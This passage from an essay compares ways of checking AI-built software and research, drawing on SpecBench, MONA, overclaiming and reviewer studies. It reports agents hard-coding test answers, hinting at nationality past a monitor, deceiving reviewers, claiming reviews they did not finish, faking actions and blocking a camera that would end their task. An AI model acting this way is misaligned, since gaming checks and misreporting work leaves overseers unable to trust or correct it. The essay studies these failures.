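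None of these projects had a comparison group, so nobody can tell how much each practice contributed. Bun had the most complete test of the whole project and an existing design, and its known faults were mostly small and specific. The other two began without such a test or design, and both needed continuing work to control duplication or drift.

### Passing tests without building a working whole

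*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests of individual features can overstate how well a whole program works. AI agents wrote 30 programs, ranging from a small reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. For each program, they received a full specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features without adding new requirements.

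Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. One agent's database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables, group rows and filter groups, but each feature had its own code. A query that used all three failed because the grouping code couldn't find the columns created by the join.

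The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents built whole programs without people reviewing their steps, and newer models may do better. Even so, the experiment tests premise C fairly directly, with automatic tests in place of the reviewer.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. Most of the failures look accidental, like the one in the database, but a few were not. One agent asked to write a C compiler stored the right outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The system discarded that attempt because it kept only the version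 that did best on the visible tests.

Adding visible tests that combined features gave mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task, but grew by 25 for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests helped when the agent could build the program and lacked only feedback from tests. They can't supply a design or cover a requirement that nobody has thought of. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden tests can't cover such requirements either.

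### Which practice catches which failure

The table rates each practice against the main ways a reviewed project can fail. No study has compared all the practices, so the ratings are inferred from how each one works. "Partly" means the practice helps only in some cases, or only if someone has foreseen the problem. For research, an end-to-end test means repeating the study on new data.

| Practice | Errors carried forward | Conflicting assumptions | Designs nobody chose | Invalid conclusions | Evidence wrongly added up | The $49 error |
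|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written design and decision records | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | If they require rounding last |
| One person answerable for the design | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | If that person thinks of prices below a cent |
| Enforced dependency rules | No | No | Yes | No | No | If they restrict who may round |
| Contracts between parts | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | If one covers the whole invoice |
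| End-to-end tests | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes, with realistic usage |
| Regression tests | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No, but they stop it returning |
| Reconciliation of totals | Yes, for quantities | Yes, for quantities | No | No | No | Yes, for each invoice separately |
| Scheduled audits | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, but late |
| Clean-up work | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

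## Who should check the whole: a person, a second AI system or one long-running agent

Someone has to write a project's design, choose its end-to-end tests and decide what a failed test means. A person could keep that job and leave only the details to AI. A second AI system could instead check the assembled work, or one agent could do the whole project, which would give it access to all its earlier decisions.

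### A person keeps the design

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for human checking in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post from the research organisation Ought. Developers train an *outcome-based* system on its final results, and its parts can be anything that makes those results score well. In a *process-based* system, people divide a task into parts they understand and judge each part directly. In one of the post's examples, a literature review on whether to take iron supplements, the reviewer defines the question, searches for studies, discards any that are poorly designed or cover the wrong people, and combines the rest. Stuhlmüller and Byun think process-based systems suit questions such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, because nobody can train a system on results that won't exist for decades. A process-based system also has no final score to game.

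They compare this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood both its modules and the plan for deploying them. Someone who builds a program through short requests may have only the modules. Stuhlmüller and Byun reply that dividing a task is itself a subtask, which an AI system could do. But somebody must still recognise a bad division, and splitting the billing program into two requests looked reasonable.

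Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI agent for a whole sequence of actions, so an early action can earn credit for making a later one score well. In one experiment, an agent writes tests for a programming task and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. The tests earn a reward for being correct but not for being thorough. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both score 1, and that the agent's code passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The totals are

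- easy tests: 1 + 1 = 2
- thorough tests: 1 + 0.6 = 1.6

so ordinary training teaches the agent to write easy tests.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each action separately:

reward = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness.

The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how things turned out. The agent now earns a reward of 1 for writing tests whether they are easy or hard, so it gains nothing by making them easy. In the experiment, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, agents given ordinary training scored higher on their own tests, but agents trained with MONA wrote better code, as measured by hidden tests.

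Another experiment is closer to a project-level flaw. An agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. But ordinary training had taught the agent to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, so its decisions still depended on nationality. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

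An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn a good plan that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until they understood how good it was. MONA also doesn't address single actions that look good but aren't, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought people could still detect and correct.

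The protection also disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions of a frozen model, the agent learned to sway that model through the tone of its summaries. This limits the use of end-to-end tests in training, because training the agent to pass them gives it an incentive to use its early steps to game the later ones.

*Automation collapse*, a post linked to the UK AI Security Institute, considers how much of the design people can hand over when AI systems do safety research. People might write the overall method and let AI fill in the details, or let AI devise the method and then judge it by experiments. The post argues that the second approach collapses into the first, because people can trust the experiments only if they have a good reason to think the experiments would expose an unsafe result. Anyone who has such a reason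 for the whole arrangement has in effect written a safe method themselves. Similarly, a test of the billing program can catch only the errors that show up with the prices somebody thought to include.

People can avoid the collapse by also checking the AI's reasoning about why its method is safe. But then they have to judge arguments that may be long and unfamiliar and combine them correctly, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably.

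### How much a person can follow

If a person is in charge of the design, the project can't safely grow beyond what that person understands. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much understanding people lose when AI writes the code. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third piece the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the chatbot-assisted code and 66.9% in the unseen code.

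The loss is small. Searching the chatbot-assisted code took about 30 seconds longer, but the chatbot had saved ten minutes of programming. More worryingly, 18 of the 33 people who rated their understanding gave both pieces of code the same score. Each task involved a single function, and some participants expected the gap to widen in larger programs.

The gap was wider when an agent edited the code itself. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) had 54 computer-science students build a browser game with either such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users completed more of the game but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they later extended that code without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot's users, despite starting from a more complete program. Students who pasted in the instructions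 and accepted every edit tended to understand least.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course whose progress stopped in the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking other parts of the product. The team blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

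Storey's remedy doesn't require one person to understand everything. Large software projects have always relied on knowledge spread across a team, and she recommends having developers explain to one another code they did not write. That answers part of the objection, since ten people can understand a larger design than one person can. But somebody still has to connect what different people know, and nobody had that job on Mars Climate Orbiter. Reviews don't automatically make those connections. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' views, reports that reviews reveal lost understanding only if reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind the code.

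### A second AI system reviews the whole

An AI reviewer can read far more than a person. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system built on the assumption that "any long-term task performed by a single agent is unreliable". By default, a model from one family, such as Claude, does the work and a model from another, such as GPT, reviews it, because models from the same family are likely to miss the same errors. The reviewer is given file locations and reads the files itself, so it doesn't depend on the first model's summary. Later, a new reviewer with no memory of the project compares the numbers in the system's paper with the raw results.

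Models from different families may still share errors because they learn from much of the same text. Tang and Yang found that using a second model adds little variety to research ideas. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixed groups of models gave more varied criticism, but varied criticism can still miss the flaw that matters. Their system also keeps revising until the reviewer's score passes a threshold (6 out of 10 by default) or four rounds are over, which can reward persuasiveness as well as quality. They report that the writing model tries to deceive the reviewer in various ways to get a higher score, so they added the checks against raw results.

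Reviewers also often believe what the writer says about the work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that separate reviewers helped when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly which kind of cheating to look for. He once asked a model to merge several attempts at a task and describe how they differed. It didn't clearly flag that the attempt with the best score had cheated, though it said so as soon as he asked.

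A reviewer may also leave part of the work unread. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files that fitted within each model's memory, such as a payment service's code or a collection of proofs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A reader who trusted every report that mentioned no gap would have been right at most 37% of the time (366 of 988).

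The researchers had planted defects in the files, and a reviewer could find some of these defects only by connecting several files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. So their main weakness here was reading too little, which is easier to fix than poor judgement. A program can record which files a reviewer opens and reject a review that skipped some. The record must be outside the agent's control, because agents can fake actions. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 contained faked actions.

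The five tasks were designed to demand thorough reading, so the rates don't apply to reviews in general. They are also weak evidence about errors that a reviewer reads but misjudges, such as the early rounding in the billing program.

### One agent does the whole project

One argument for a single long-running agent is that it can keep context that separate short requests lose. An agent that wrote both the rounding code and the summing code could notice that they don't fit together, while a new session may know nothing about the first request. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced those built from separate, understandable parts and did much better. A commenter on their post suggests that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent specifying the outcome than designing complicated processes. For the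 billing program, a one-sentence requirement for the whole invoice would have helped more than a careful review of both steps.

But an agent that has all the information can still lose track of it. In *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026), models explored computer-generated programs and regularly wrote down the architecture as they understood it. One small model's account stayed stable, while a larger model from the same family left out parts it had already found.

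Greenblatt also found that long-running agents often stopped early and said they had finished. He asked Opus 4.5 to change a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them, and it didn't add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

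Greenblatt's best remedy brought back some short steps and separate checks. A planning agent split the project into smaller tasks, reviewed each worker's output, and created a new task for anything missing. His tasks were unusually hard to check, and he expected far fewer of these problems in ordinary, closely supervised programming. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar behaviour to persist in work on which even experts disagree.

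Smyth and colleagues' results suggest that making models more capable won't by itself solve the reporting problem. Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were no more likely to report that a review was incomplete. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for reporting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents led to more complete reviews, but at least 83% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

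It is hard to know how common false reports by AI agents are in everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. This method can't find false reports that nobody questioned. In one of the collected cases, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every instruction for building the database.

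Trusting a long-running agent also means trusting its goal. The MONA paper tested an agent in a simple simulated world, rewarding it for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task after the first box. As training took more future steps into account, the agent became more likely to block the camera and push in a second box. Hubinger's warning about training on long-term outcomes concerns far more capable agents, but the incentive is the same.

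### Where the three answers differ

The table shows what each arrangement relies on, how it could still miss the $49 error, and an experiment that would help judge it.

| Who puts the work together | What must be true | How the $49 error could survive | A useful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The person understands the design and sees when a step doesn't fit | The person never thinks of prices below a cent | Plant project-level flaws in programs much larger than one function |
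| A separate AI reviewer | It reads the work and makes different mistakes from the writer | It also treats rounding each item as normal | Count how often writer and reviewer miss the same planted flaws |
| One long-running agent | Its goal matches the user's and its reports are accurate | It tests only ordinary prices and reports success | Compare its reports with independent logs over several weeks of work |

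Better models could change the conclusions about AI reviewers and long-running agents within months. A person's capacity to follow a design will probably change more slowly, although AI explanations may help. A developer might therefore reasonably expect to hand over more of the work to AI in time. But stronger models could still make the same errors as one another, and the evidence on misleading reports gives little reason to assume that reliability will improve as fast as ability.

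Teams can also combine the arrangements. A person could write the requirement for the whole invoice, an agent could build the program, and a reviewer from another model family could read all the files and look for inputs that make the program violate the requirement. If the reviewer tried 10,000 uses at $0.0049 each, the program would fail, and it would matter little whether the reviewer or the agent had better judgement.

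That works because anyone can compare $0 with $49. It helps much less with a safety assessment, where no one can look up the true risk and a person may have to decide whether to believe a long argument. For work like that, the disagreement over who should put the pieces together is about whose judgement to trust, and a better test can't settle it.
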